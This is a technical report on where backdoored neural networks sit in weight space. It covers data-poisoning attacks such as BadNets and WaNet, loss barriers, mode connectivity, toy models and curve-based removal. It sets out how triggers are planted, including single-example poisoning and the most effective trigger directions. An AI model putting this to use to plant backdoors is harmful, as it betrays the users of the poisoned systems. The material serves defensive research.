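# Where a backdoor sits in weight space: the loss-landscape geometry of backdoored and clean neural networks

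## Backdoors, loss surfaces and paths between trained networks

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by an attacker. A backdoored image classifier is about as accurate as any other on ordinary pictures, but when a picture contains the trigger, such as a small bright square in one corner, it returns the attacker's label. For a given network design, a backdoored network and a clean one differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each network can therefore be treated as a point in the space of possible weights, and we can ask where the backdoored networks lie and whether a path connects them to clean ones through networks that all work.

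Security researchers described backdoors in neural networks in 2017. A year later, two other groups, working outside security, found continuous paths in weight space that connect independently trained networks and pass through networks that also perform well.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who sends a network's design to an outside trainer and gets weights back. The customer tests the network on held-out images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. Because the customer has fixed the design, a dishonest trainer cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and has to implement the backdoor through the weights alone.

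Gu and colleagues inserted the backdoor by poisoning the training data. They took a random share of the MNIST handwritten digits, added copies with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, gave each copy the attacker's label and trained on the mixture in the ordinary way. That corner is always dark in the original pictures, so the pixel perfectly predicts the false label, and weights that respond to it reduce the training error. The experiment covered all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The backdoored networks missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of digits with the added pixel. Their error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honest network with 99.5% accuracy, so a customer who tests only on clean pictures has no way to notice the backdoor.

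The attacker does not need to run the training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers an insider who adds a few pictures to the training set of a face recognition system. With about 50 poisoned pictures in a set of around 600,000, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Two numbers describe the result of such an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs to which it gives the attacker's target label. If the test pictures include some that already belong to the target class, a clean ten-class network will have an ASR of about 10%, because it labels those pictures correctly. A low ASR means only that the network rarely gives triggered pictures the target label. It may still mislabel them in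 other ways.

A handful of attacks recur in the geometric experiments:

- BadNets replaces a fixed patch of the picture with a fixed pattern.
- Blended, which comes from Chen and colleagues, mixes a trigger image faintly into the whole picture.
- WaNet, by Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the picture very slightly with one fixed, smooth warp.
- SSBA, from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), adds an invisible pattern that differs from picture to picture.
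- SIG, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), lays faint sinusoidal stripes over training pictures that already belong to the target class, so that every label stays correct.
- A composite trigger consists of benign features, such as two ordinary objects, that set off the backdoor only when they occur together.

SIG adds the same pattern to every picture. In the notation of *UltraClean* (2023), a later paper on defences, it adds $\Delta \sin(2\pi j f/m)$ to each pixel in column $j$ of a picture with $m$ columns, where $\Delta$ is the strength and $f$ the frequency. A warp moves the pixels already there, so the change depends on the picture. Nguyen and Tran also found that networks trained in the usual way on warped pictures learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. They fixed this by including pictures with other, random warps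 under their true labels, which forces the network to respond only to the chosen warp. A geometric finding about corner patches may well not hold for warping triggers.

### Two loss surfaces over the same weights

A network with $N$ weights is a point in a space of $N$ dimensions. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in this research, $N$ is about 274,000. A loss measures how badly a network does on some set of examples. If we picture the loss as a height above each point, training moves the network downhill.

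The surface depends on the examples as well as on the weights. Change the examples and there is a different surface over the same ground. For backdoors two surfaces matter:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(W) = \text{average of } \ell(f_W(x),\, y), \qquad L_{\text{backdoor}}(W) = \text{average of } \ell(f_W(B(x)),\, c).$$

Here $f_W$ is the network with weights $W$, $x$ is an ordinary input, $y$ is its correct label, $B(x)$ is the same input with the trigger inserted, and $c$ is the attacker's target label. The penalty $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the relevant label. Clean loss is low when the network classifies ordinary inputs correctly, and backdoor loss is low when it gives triggered inputs the label $c$, so a defender wants backdoor loss to be high.

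A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3. A clean network's backdoor loss is normally well above that, because the network still recognises the image despite the trigger and gives almost no probability to the target label. ASR follows backdoor loss only loosely, because it measures how often the target label is the top prediction, not how much probability that label receives.

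If the attacker replaces a share $\rho$ of the training set with relabelled, triggered pictures, training minimises roughly $(1-\rho)L_{\text{clean}} + \rho L_{\text{backdoor}}$ and ends at a point that is low on both loss surfaces. (SIG is an exception, since it changes no labels.) In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and trained two VGG networks on it. Their error on clean pictures was 15% and 13%, against 12% for untampered networks. On triggered pictures the attack failed 0.07% and 2% of the time. The backdoored networks are therefore at nearly the same height as untampered ones on the clean surface, and very low on the backdoor surface.

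### Straight paths and barriers

The simplest way to travel between two networks of the same design, with weights $W_0$ and $W_1$, is a straight line:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Every value of $t$ gives a complete network that we can test like any other. Each of its weights is a mixture of the corresponding weights in the two original networks. A path is a low-loss path for a given loss if that loss stays low along the whole path.

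Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the barrier between the two networks as

$$\max_{t}\;\Big[\,L(W(t)) - \big((1-t)\,L(W_0) + t\,L(W_1)\big)\Big].$$

The subtracted term is the linear interpolation between the losses at the two endpoints. Suppose the clean loss is 0.2 at a backdoored network $W_0$, 0.1 at a clean network $W_1$, and peaks at 0.9 halfway between them. The interpolated loss at the halfway point is 0.15, so the barrier is $0.9 - 0.15 = 0.75$.

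The backdoor loss over the same path might be 0.1 at the backdoored end, where the attack works, and 6.1 at the clean end, where the target label gets a probability of about 0.2%. If the loss rises evenly between the two ends, it never goes above the straight line joining those values, so the barrier is zero even though the network loses its backdoor along the way.

An older definition gives a different answer. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) subtract the mean of the two end values from the highest value on the path. They used error rates, but the calculation applies to any loss. The invented numbers below compare the two measures on three paths with the same end values.

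| Backdoor loss at | t = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | t = 1 | Barrier above the joining line | Highest value minus mean of ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even climb | 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Early climb | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Late climb | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 0 | 3.0 |

Measured from the mean, all three come out at 3.0, which reflects only the gap between the ends. The line joining the ends is a better baseline here, and "barrier" will always mean a rise above that line. The early climb has a barrier even though its loss never exceeds that of the clean end. The late climb, like the even one, has no barrier, yet its backdoor still works halfway along. Determining what happens to an attack therefore requires the whole curve, preferably with the ASR beside it.

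The two definitions agree when the end networks have equal loss, so the difference rarely matters in studies of clean accuracy alone. Both are still used. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean of the two end losses, for networks of about equal loss, while *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) measures from the straight line joining the end losses because its end networks can differ. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) uses a third definition, which counts any monotonic increase in loss along the path as a barrier. All three climbs in the table meet that definition.

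Entezari and colleagues measured only the midpoint, after checking that in their experiments it gave almost exactly the same value as the full search. This shortcut can fail when the two ends are unequal. In the early climb, for example, it would give 2.8 instead of 3.5.

A network's loss changes continuously with its weights, so any path, straight or curved, from a network with a working backdoor to a clean one must pass through every value of backdoor loss between those of its two ends. Backdoor loss can stay low along a whole path only if both ends carry the backdoor, because it is high in a clean network.

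### Curved paths, straight paths and basins

Until 2018, the usual picture of the loss surface had each trained network at the bottom of its own valley. Test error along straight lines between networks seemed to confirm this. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and measured test error along the line between their trained weights. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the error in the middle of the line reached 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. For two residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, it reached 80% and 66%.

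They then held the two trained networks fixed, placed a third, adjustable point between them, and trained that point so that the networks along the resulting bent path had low loss on average. With one bend, training loss and test error were nearly constant from end to end, and a smooth Bezier curve did equally well. There was also more than one low-loss path. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks put the bend in places 29.6 units apart, when the networks themselves were 50 units apart.

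Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found such paths with a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of networks between two trained ones and moved each one towards lower loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the networks didn't slide towards the ends. Where the loss still peaked between two neighbours, they inserted more networks. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, average test error was 8.5% at the ends and 8.9% at the worst point of the path. Training loss rose from 0.016 to 0.032, a small rise compared with the 2.3 of an untrained network.

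Draxler and colleagues concluded from this that trained networks form a single connected region of low loss. They tested ten networks for each design, all trained on clean data, so the claim of a single region is an extrapolation, and it was never meant to cover backdoors. Finding a path shows that two networks are connected, but failing to find one doesn't show that they are disconnected, because the search may have got stuck.

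Low-loss curves can be joined end to end. If one curve connects network A to B and another connects B to C, the highest loss on the combined path from A to C is no more than the larger of the two curves' maximum losses. Straight paths can't be combined this way, because loss can be low along the lines from A to B and from B to C but high along the line from A to C. Being connected by a low-loss straight line is therefore a much stronger condition on two networks than being connected by a low-loss curve.

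Frankle and colleagues named this stronger property linear mode connectivity. Two networks have it when the barrier on the straight line between them is close to zero. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with the data in a different random order. Then they measured test error along the line between the copies, counting a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier. When the copies were made at the very start, error along the line usually rose to the level of guessing. Copies of ResNet-20 made after only 3% of training were linearly connected at the end. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, the copies had to be made after 20% of training. On the smaller networks, giving the copies a full-length training run after the split made no difference, so the result isn't explained by late copies having less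 time to drift apart.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no loss barrier on the straight line between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between networks trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. Most backdoor repair methods start from the backdoored network and adjust it, so the lack of a barrier between the backdoored and repaired networks on clean data may reflect their shared history and have nothing to do with the backdoor. When two networks have no shared history, part of the barrier between them may come from the arbitrary order of their neurons.

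Neyshabur and colleagues also objected to loose use of the word "basin". Because curves seem to connect all trained networks, they reserved the word for regions that straight lines can cross. In this report, a basin is a set of weights whose members can be joined by straight lines without a barrier in a stated loss. Neyshabur and colleagues' formal definition also requires the loss to be nearly the same throughout the basin. That condition would exclude the even climb in the table, whose two ends have no barrier between them but treat the trigger completely differently. Any claim that two networks share a basin in backdoor loss should therefore include the backdoor loss of each.

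Whether a path between two networks has a barrier depends on which loss is measured, as Zhao and colleagues showed in an early example. They connected an ordinary network to one trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations designed to cause mistakes. The path they found had no barrier in the standard loss but had one in the loss on adversarial examples.

When someone reports that backdoored and clean networks are connected, it is useful to ask whether they found a path and between which networks, whether the clean loss or the backdoor loss stayed low along it, and whether it was a straight line or a trained curve.

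## Models simple enough to solve: why clean data leaves the trigger response open

In a model with only two weights, we can work out every loss and every path exactly. Let each picture have two parts. The first, $x$, stands for its ordinary content and equals $+1$ or $-1$, which is also the correct label. The second, $s$, is 1 if the picture contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The model computes the score

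$$f(x,s) = w\,x + v\,s$$

and answers $+1$ when the score is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. The attacker's target label is $+1$, so only pictures with $x=-1$ are worth attacking.

The clean model has weights $(w,v)=(1,0)$, so its score does not depend on the trigger. The backdoored model has weights $(1,\,1.6)$. Both models give the same score on every picture without a trigger, but on a triggered picture with $x=-1$ the backdoored model's score is $-1+1.6=0.6$, so it predicts $+1$.

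### The line between the two models

Take the squared loss, half the square of the gap between the score and the desired label. Clean pictures have $s=0$, and the attack concerns pictures with $x=-1$ and $s=1$, so the two losses are

$$L_{\text{clean}} = \tfrac12(1-w)^2, \qquad L_{\text{backdoor}} = \tfrac12(1+w-v)^2.$$

On the straight line from the backdoored model to the clean one, $w$ stays at 1 and $v$ falls evenly from 1.6 to 0.

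| Position $t$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger weight $v$ | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Clean loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backdoor loss | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 2 |
| Score on triggered $x=-1$ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1 |

Clean loss is constant along the whole line, but the attack stops working at $t=0.375$, where $v$ falls below 1 and the picture's own content outweighs the trigger. Backdoor loss has no barrier either. At the midpoint it is 0.72, below 1.04, the average of its values at the two ends.

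Every model with $w=1$ has zero clean loss, whatever its $v$. These models form a flat valley in the clean loss, and the backdoor works where $v$ is above 1. Clean and backdoored models are therefore in the same basin, and someone with only clean pictures can't tell where in the valley a model lies.

### What clean training can change

Training moves each weight against its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For the clean loss,

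$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{clean}}}{\partial w} = -(1-w), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{clean}}}{\partial v} = 0.$$

The second gradient is zero because the model multiplies $v$ by $s$, and $s$ is 0 in every clean picture. At $(1,\,1.6)$ the first gradient is zero too, so training on clean data never changes the backdoored model.

Training on triggered pictures with their true labels would change this. Their loss is $\tfrac12(1-w+v)^2$, whose gradient in $v$ is 1.6 at the backdoored model, so gradient descent would quickly lower $v$. This gradient points exactly opposite to the gradient of the backdoor loss. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) analyses removal under a similar condition, in which the gradients of the removal task are parallel to those of the backdoor. However, a defender usually doesn't know the trigger and has to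 guess it or work without it.

Even without triggered pictures, clean training can stop the attack if it includes weight decay, a commonly used penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda(w^2+v^2)$ on large weights. The penalty shrinks $v$ by the same small fraction at every step, while the clean pictures hold $w$ close to 1, so $v$ eventually drops below $w$. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves more generally that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes the backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The clean loss in our example is flat in $v$, so the theorem applies only when the penalty adds curvature in that direction.

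Clean training with cross-entropy can also stop the attack. The loss keeps falling as scores grow, so training keeps raising $w$, and the attack fails once $w$ passes 1.6. But $v$ hasn't changed, so a trigger twice as strong would still work.

Now suppose that clean pictures contain a faint, random trace of the trigger pattern, unrelated to their labels, with mean zero and variance $q$. The clean loss gains a term $\tfrac12 q v^2$, and its gradient in $v$ becomes $qv$ instead of zero. Because the trigger weight $v$ now affects the model's output on clean pictures, clean training shrinks it toward zero.

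If the trigger response in a real network had its own weights, repair on clean data could not change them. So when such repair works, and neither weight decay nor growing clean scores explain it, the trigger response must share weights with clean features.

Deep networks show signs of both situations. According to *Fine-Pruning* (2018), neurons that carry a backdoor can be inactive on clean inputs, so their gradients are close to zero and fine-tuning barely changes them. *Fine-Pruning* therefore removes the inactive neurons before fine-tuning. An attacker who anticipates this must put the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also activate, where fine-tuning can affect it. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), fine-tuning on 5% of the clean training data changed most neuron weights only slightly. The suggested explanation is that the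 network already fits those images, so the gradients are small, as in the two-weight model.

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned a residual network on all the available clean data after each of four attacks. Clean loss fell, but backdoor loss stayed low for WaNet, SSBA and Input-aware, an attack whose trigger varies with the picture. Only the BadNets backdoor weakened much. They then moved the weights a little further along the straight line from the backdoored weights through the fine-tuned ones. Backdoor loss rose sharply and ASR dropped, with little harm to clean loss. So moving in the direction of clean training did affect triggered pictures, which is hard to reconcile with a completely separate set of trigger weights. But the experiment doesn't show whether the trigger shares weights with the clean features or whether those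 features grew until they outweighed it, as $w$ does under cross-entropy.

### Averaging backdoored models

Merging combines several networks by averaging their weights. To see what it does to backdoors, give the model a weight for each of two triggers, so that its weights are $(w, v_1, v_2)$. One attacker has produced $(1,\,1.6,\,0)$ and another $(1,\,0,\,1.6)$. Their average is

$$\tfrac12\big[(1,\,1.6,\,0)+(1,\,0,\,1.6)\big] = (1,\;0.8,\;0.8).$$

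On a picture with $x=-1$, either trigger alone now gives a score of $-1+0.8=-0.2$, so both attacks fail. A picture with both triggers still scores $+0.6$ and gets the attacker's label, so testing the triggers one at a time would miss this. If both attackers had used the same trigger, averaging $(1,\,1.6)$ with itself would give $(1,\,1.6)$, leaving the backdoor unchanged.

If a share $m$ of the merged models carries the same trigger and the rest are clean, the average has $v=1.6m$. The attack works if $m$ is above 62.5%, so two backdoored models out of three are enough. With a trigger weight of 2.4 instead of 1.6, one out of two would be. Whether a backdoor survives merging therefore depends on its strength relative to the clean score as well as its direction, which complicates the merging experiments on real networks.

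### Unused directions in the data

In our example, clean data never use one of the coordinates. Real inputs have no coordinate reserved for triggers, but clean data often leave some directions of the input space unused. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) studied linear classifiers when clean data lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the input. They proved that if enough relabelled training examples carry a fixed trigger perpendicular to that subspace, training yields a classifier that is accurate on clean data and wrong on triggered data. The attack needs enough poisoned examples, but they can be a vanishingly small share of the training set. If there are enough spare dimensions, the trigger can point in a random direction.

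They describe this as "learning two classifiers in one" and measure how far a type of model can do it by its memorization capacity, the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs it can label in any way we like while still labelling clean data correctly. The triggered pictures in our example form one such set. A large positive $v$ gives them all the label $+1$, a large negative $v$ gives them all $-1$, and neither affects the clean pictures. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the result as saying that a successful backdoor exists if and only if the capacity for sets of triggered inputs is above zero.

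However, a small trigger needs large weights. In the two-weight model, a trigger of strength 0.1 works only if $v$ is above 10. Manoj and Blum proved a related result about the margin, the distance between the clean data and the decision boundary. If a trigger shifts inputs by no more than the margin, a learner with suitably bounded weights can't fit a sufficiently poisoned training set, and this failure reveals the poisoning.

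Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, studied learners flexible enough to fit poisoned data as well as clean data. They proved that if clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction succeeds. For Gaussian data that vary in every direction, the best trigger lies along the direction of least variance, and its squared length must grow like $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Their definition of success is weak, because it requires only that the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs stay within some constant multiple of a clean model's error as $n$ grows, and the constant could be large. They also assumed that the attacker poisons a fixed share of the data, and left open whether a vanishing share could suffice.

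### One poisoned example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that an attacker who has seen none of the training examples can plant a backdoor with a single poisoned one. The attacker knows only how many training examples there are, a limit $R$ on their length, the training method and its settings, and a bound on the model's outputs.

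For linear classification, training minimises $\tfrac12\|f\|^2$ plus $\beta$ times the total hinge loss, where $f$ is the weight vector. An example with input $x$ and label $y$ has hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-y\,f\cdot x)$, which is zero once its score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The poisoned example has length $r$, a random direction and the label $+1$. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so with high probability the cosine of its angle with every clean example is below some small $\tau$. The theorem requires

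$$\beta r^2 - \beta\, n\, \tau R\, r > 1.$$

At the end of training, $f$ is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and by a number between 0 and $\beta$. That number is $\beta$ for any example with a positive hinge loss. If the poisoned example had a positive hinge loss, it would add $\beta r^2$ to its own score, and the $n$ clean examples could subtract at most $\beta n\tau Rr$. Its score would then be above 1 and its hinge loss would be zero, which is a contradiction. So training must fit the poisoned example, which gives $f$ a component along that example's direction. At test time, adding a strong enough trigger along that direction makes $f$ label every clean input $+1$.

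Their theorem for linear regression is similar, but the attacker has to make the model output an exact number instead of just the right sign, and therefore also needs to query the trained model.

If clean data have no extent in the poisoned direction, $\tau$ is zero and the condition becomes $r^2>1/\beta$. Peinemann and colleagues proved that the best poisoned model and the best clean model then give identical outputs on all clean data. The weight vector splits into a clean part and a perpendicular trigger part, whose squared lengths add up to that of the whole vector, so training solves a separate problem for each part and adds the solutions. To check this, the team added a coordinate to real data and set it to zero in every clean example. The two models' predictions on 100 test inputs were identical when truncated to two decimals.

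This exact equality depends on the poisoned example containing only the trigger, whereas a BadNets picture also contains a digit. In the two-weight model, poisoned pictures with $x=-1$ and the label $+1$ pull $w$ down and $v$ up. If weight decay keeps $v$ below 2, some of the pull on $w$ remains.

When clean data do extend in the poisoned direction, the guarantee about clean error is looser:

$$\text{error}_{\text{clean}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-1/n}\;\text{error}_{\text{poisoned}}.$$

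Both errors measure how far the poisoned model is from the best possible predictor, one on clean data and the other on the poisoned mixture. With 1,000 examples the factor is only 1.001, so the model is guaranteed to do well on clean data if it learns the mixture well, but not otherwise.

The theorems for neural networks cover ReLU networks, in which each neuron outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. They assume squared loss, very wide layers, no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input) and training that moves the weights only a little from their random start. Under these conditions, training eventually gives the poisoned example $x_p$ a score above $1-\varphi$, for a chosen $\varphi$ below 1. Without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, which leads to

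$$f(x+\alpha x_p) \;\ge\; \alpha(1-\varphi) - L\,\|x\|.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the test trigger and $L$ bounds how fast the output can change near $x_p$. The first term grows with $\alpha$ and the second doesn't, so a strong enough trigger outweighs any input of limited length.

Peinemann and colleagues tested classification on five data sets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and regression on two more. In the classification tests, one poisoned example was enough to make the model assign the attacker's label to every triggered test input, with at most a modest loss of clean accuracy. The poisoned examples could be much shorter than the theorems require. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, but the test trigger was about four times that length. The study did not test whether a defender would spot such a trigger, which is nothing like a small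 patch in a corner.

### When a stronger trigger weakens the attack

So far the trigger has had the same strength, 1, in training and in use. An attacker may be free to choose the strength in training but not in use, where it might depend on the size of a sticker. Call the training strength $\alpha$ and keep the test strength at 1. Hold $w$ at 1, and let training minimise $\tfrac12\rho(2-\alpha v)^2+\tfrac12\lambda v^2$, where $\rho$ is the weight given to poisoned pictures and $\lambda$ the weight decay. The solution is $v = 2\rho\alpha/(\lambda+\rho\alpha^2)$. If $\rho$ is four times $\lambda$, we get these values:

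| Training strength $\alpha$ | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger weight $v$ | 0.77 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Score on triggered $x=-1$ | −0.23 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.06 | −0.51 |

The original backdoored model has $\alpha=1$. If the training trigger is very weak, fitting it would require a large $v$ for too little benefit, so the model barely learns it. With a very strong training trigger, the model can fit the poisoned pictures using a $v$ that is too small to produce a response to the weaker trigger used later.

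Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved that the same thing happens in high dimensions. Their clean data are two Gaussian clouds with opposite means and the same covariance, and the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples. The attacker adds $\alpha$ times a fixed unit vector to some examples of one class and flips their labels. The trigger has to be nearly perpendicular to the difference between the class means. For squared loss, the average component of the learned weights along the trigger is, to leading order,

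$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\,\alpha}{B + D\,\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $D$ are positive and don't depend on $\alpha$. This has the same form as the formula for $v$ above. It peaks at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/D}$ and then falls towards zero. For logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, they proved that there is a peak at some finite strength, after which the component shrinks at least as fast as $\log\alpha/\alpha$. An earlier analysis, *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), had treated backdoors in linear regression only.

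Wang and colleagues had concluded that a larger trigger always makes a stronger attack. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, doubling a patch's brightness value from 15 to 30 raised the attack's success rate from 87% to 99%. The two results are compatible, because Wang and colleagues' theory uses the same trigger in training and testing. If the two-weight model also uses the same trigger for both, its triggered score is $-1+\alpha v$, which rises steadily towards 1.

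Flynn and colleagues also proved that, for squared loss, the most effective trigger direction is the one in which clean data vary least. The trigger component increases with $1/(\lambda+\tau\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of clean data in that direction and $\tau$ is now a positive constant set by the data and the penalty. Weight decay and clean variance limit the trigger weight in the same way, as in the two-weight model. In a direction that clean data don't use, $\sigma^2$ is zero, so only the penalty limits the trigger weight.

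Stronger training triggers also raised clean accuracy. Poisoned examples with a weak trigger look like ordinary examples with the wrong label and interfere with the clean task, but a strong trigger sets them apart. This gain depends on limited data. In Flynn and colleagues' calculation for CIFAR-10, with about three training images per input dimension, noise from the finite sample made up about 20% of the variance in the classifier's output. With unlimited data that noise disappears, and clean accuracy levels off instead of continuing to rise with $\alpha$.

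They also show that, with unlimited data and a loss such as the logistic, the poisoned solution's weights approach those of the solution trained without the poisoned examples as $\alpha$ grows, but a test trigger as strong as the training one still works. Being close to a clean model in weight space is therefore not evidence that a model has no backdoor.

Flynn and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and cars, with a 2-by-2-pixel patch in one corner and a 5% poisoning rate. Logistic regression followed the predicted curves closely. ResNet-18, a deep network the theory does not cover, showed the same patterns over 25 runs: clean accuracy rose with the training strength, ASR peaked and then declined, and low-variance directions were the most vulnerable.

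### What does not carry over to deep networks

A linear model with any of these losses has a convex loss surface, so no straight line between two models can have a barrier, in clean loss or backdoor loss. It also has no hidden neurons to reorder. We therefore can't use the solvable models to determine whether barriers separate backdoored deep networks from clean ones. The theorems for ReLU networks don't help much, because they cover only networks whose weights stay close to their random start, where a very wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights.

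An unused direction in the input doesn't guarantee unused weights either. In a fully connected first layer, the weights on the BadNets corner pixel would get no gradient from clean data, just like $v$, because that pixel is always dark in clean digits. But a convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, so the weights that detect a bright pixel in the corner also process the strokes of the digits, and clean training can change them.

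In the two-weight model, the clean gradient lies along $w$ alone, but the backdoor gradient has equal components along $w$ and $v$, because a triggered picture still contains $x$. The two gradients are therefore 45 degrees apart, not perpendicular, even though the trigger has its own weight. This makes gradient angles measured in real networks harder to interpret.

The one-poison theorems and the theory of trigger strength both assume that the trigger adds a fixed vector to the input, so neither covers WaNet's trigger, which warps the input instead.

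## Attack success along curves trained on clean data

In the two-weight model, clean training never changes the trigger weight, so a path trained on clean pictures between two backdoored models would keep the backdoor along its whole length. But in the first experiment of this kind on deep networks, Zhao and colleagues joined two backdoored networks by a curve trained only on clean pictures, and the attack worked at both ends but failed almost everywhere in between. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the backdoor in the same way, using a curve between a backdoored network and its own fine-tuned copy, and most attacks survived.

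### Training the middle point

Zhao and colleagues used a quadratic Bezier curve. With end networks $W_0$ and $W_1$ and a third set of weights $\theta$, the curve is

$$\varphi(t) = (1-t)^2\,W_0 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\,W_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The three coefficients always add up to 1. They are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 at $t=0.1$, and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 at $t=0.5$. The curve therefore bends towards $\theta$ but usually doesn't pass through it.

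Training leaves the two ends alone and adjusts only $\theta$. Each step picks a random $t$, builds the network $\varphi(t)$ and measures its loss on some clean pictures. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the middle point:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{clean}}(\varphi(t))}{\partial \theta} = 2t(1-t)\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\varphi(t)).$$

Peng and colleagues start $\theta$ halfway between the ends, which makes the initial curve a straight line. If $\delta$ is the distance and direction that $\theta$ has moved since then, the curve becomes

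$$\varphi(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\delta.$$

Training bends a straight path until the average clean loss along it is low. It uses no triggered images, so any effect on the backdoor is incidental.

### Two backdoored ends with working clean networks between them

Zhao and colleagues trained two VGG networks on CIFAR-10, with a white block in the bottom right corner of 10% of the training pictures as the trigger. They then trained the curve between them on at most 2,500 clean pictures from the test set and evaluated it on 5,000 others. The attack success rate was close to 100% at both ends and close to zero from $t=0.1$ to $t=0.9$.

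Away from the ends of the curve, the networks also recognised triggered pictures again, rather than giving them a different wrong label. Their error on these pictures, measured against the true labels, followed their error on clean pictures.

Backdoor loss is low at both ends of this curve, with a high barrier between them. Clean loss changes much less if the curve is trained on enough clean images. Between two untampered VGG networks, test accuracy fell by at most 5 percentage points along a curve trained on 2,500 images, and by at most 10 along one trained on 1,000. Accuracy was usually lowest near the middle of the curve.

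A curve trained on very few pictures is no longer a low-loss path. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times on a backdoored residual network, varying the starting point and the learning rate. Average clean accuracy at four points on the curve ranged from 79% to 87% with 2,500 pictures, and from 37% to 69% with 50. Average ASR never exceeded 3.2%, but a low ASR is of little use in a network that misclassifies most clean pictures.

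The team compared the curve with simpler ways of changing a backdoored network. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The curve's figures are for $t=0.1$ on CIFAR-10 and $t=0.2$ on SVHN.

| Method | CIFAR-10, VGG, 2,500 pictures | CIFAR-10, VGG, 250 pictures | SVHN, ResNet, 2,500 pictures | SVHN, ResNet, 250 pictures |
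|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 88 / 1.1 | 77 / 3.3 | 96 / 2.5 | 89 / 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 84 / 1.5 | 74 / 1.9 | 96 / 14 | 89 / 63 |
| Training from scratch | 50 / 0.4 | 30 / 3.2 | 87 / 3 | 34 / 2.2 |
| Pruning, then retraining | 88 / 43 | 82 / 79 | 96 / 80 | 91 / 92 |
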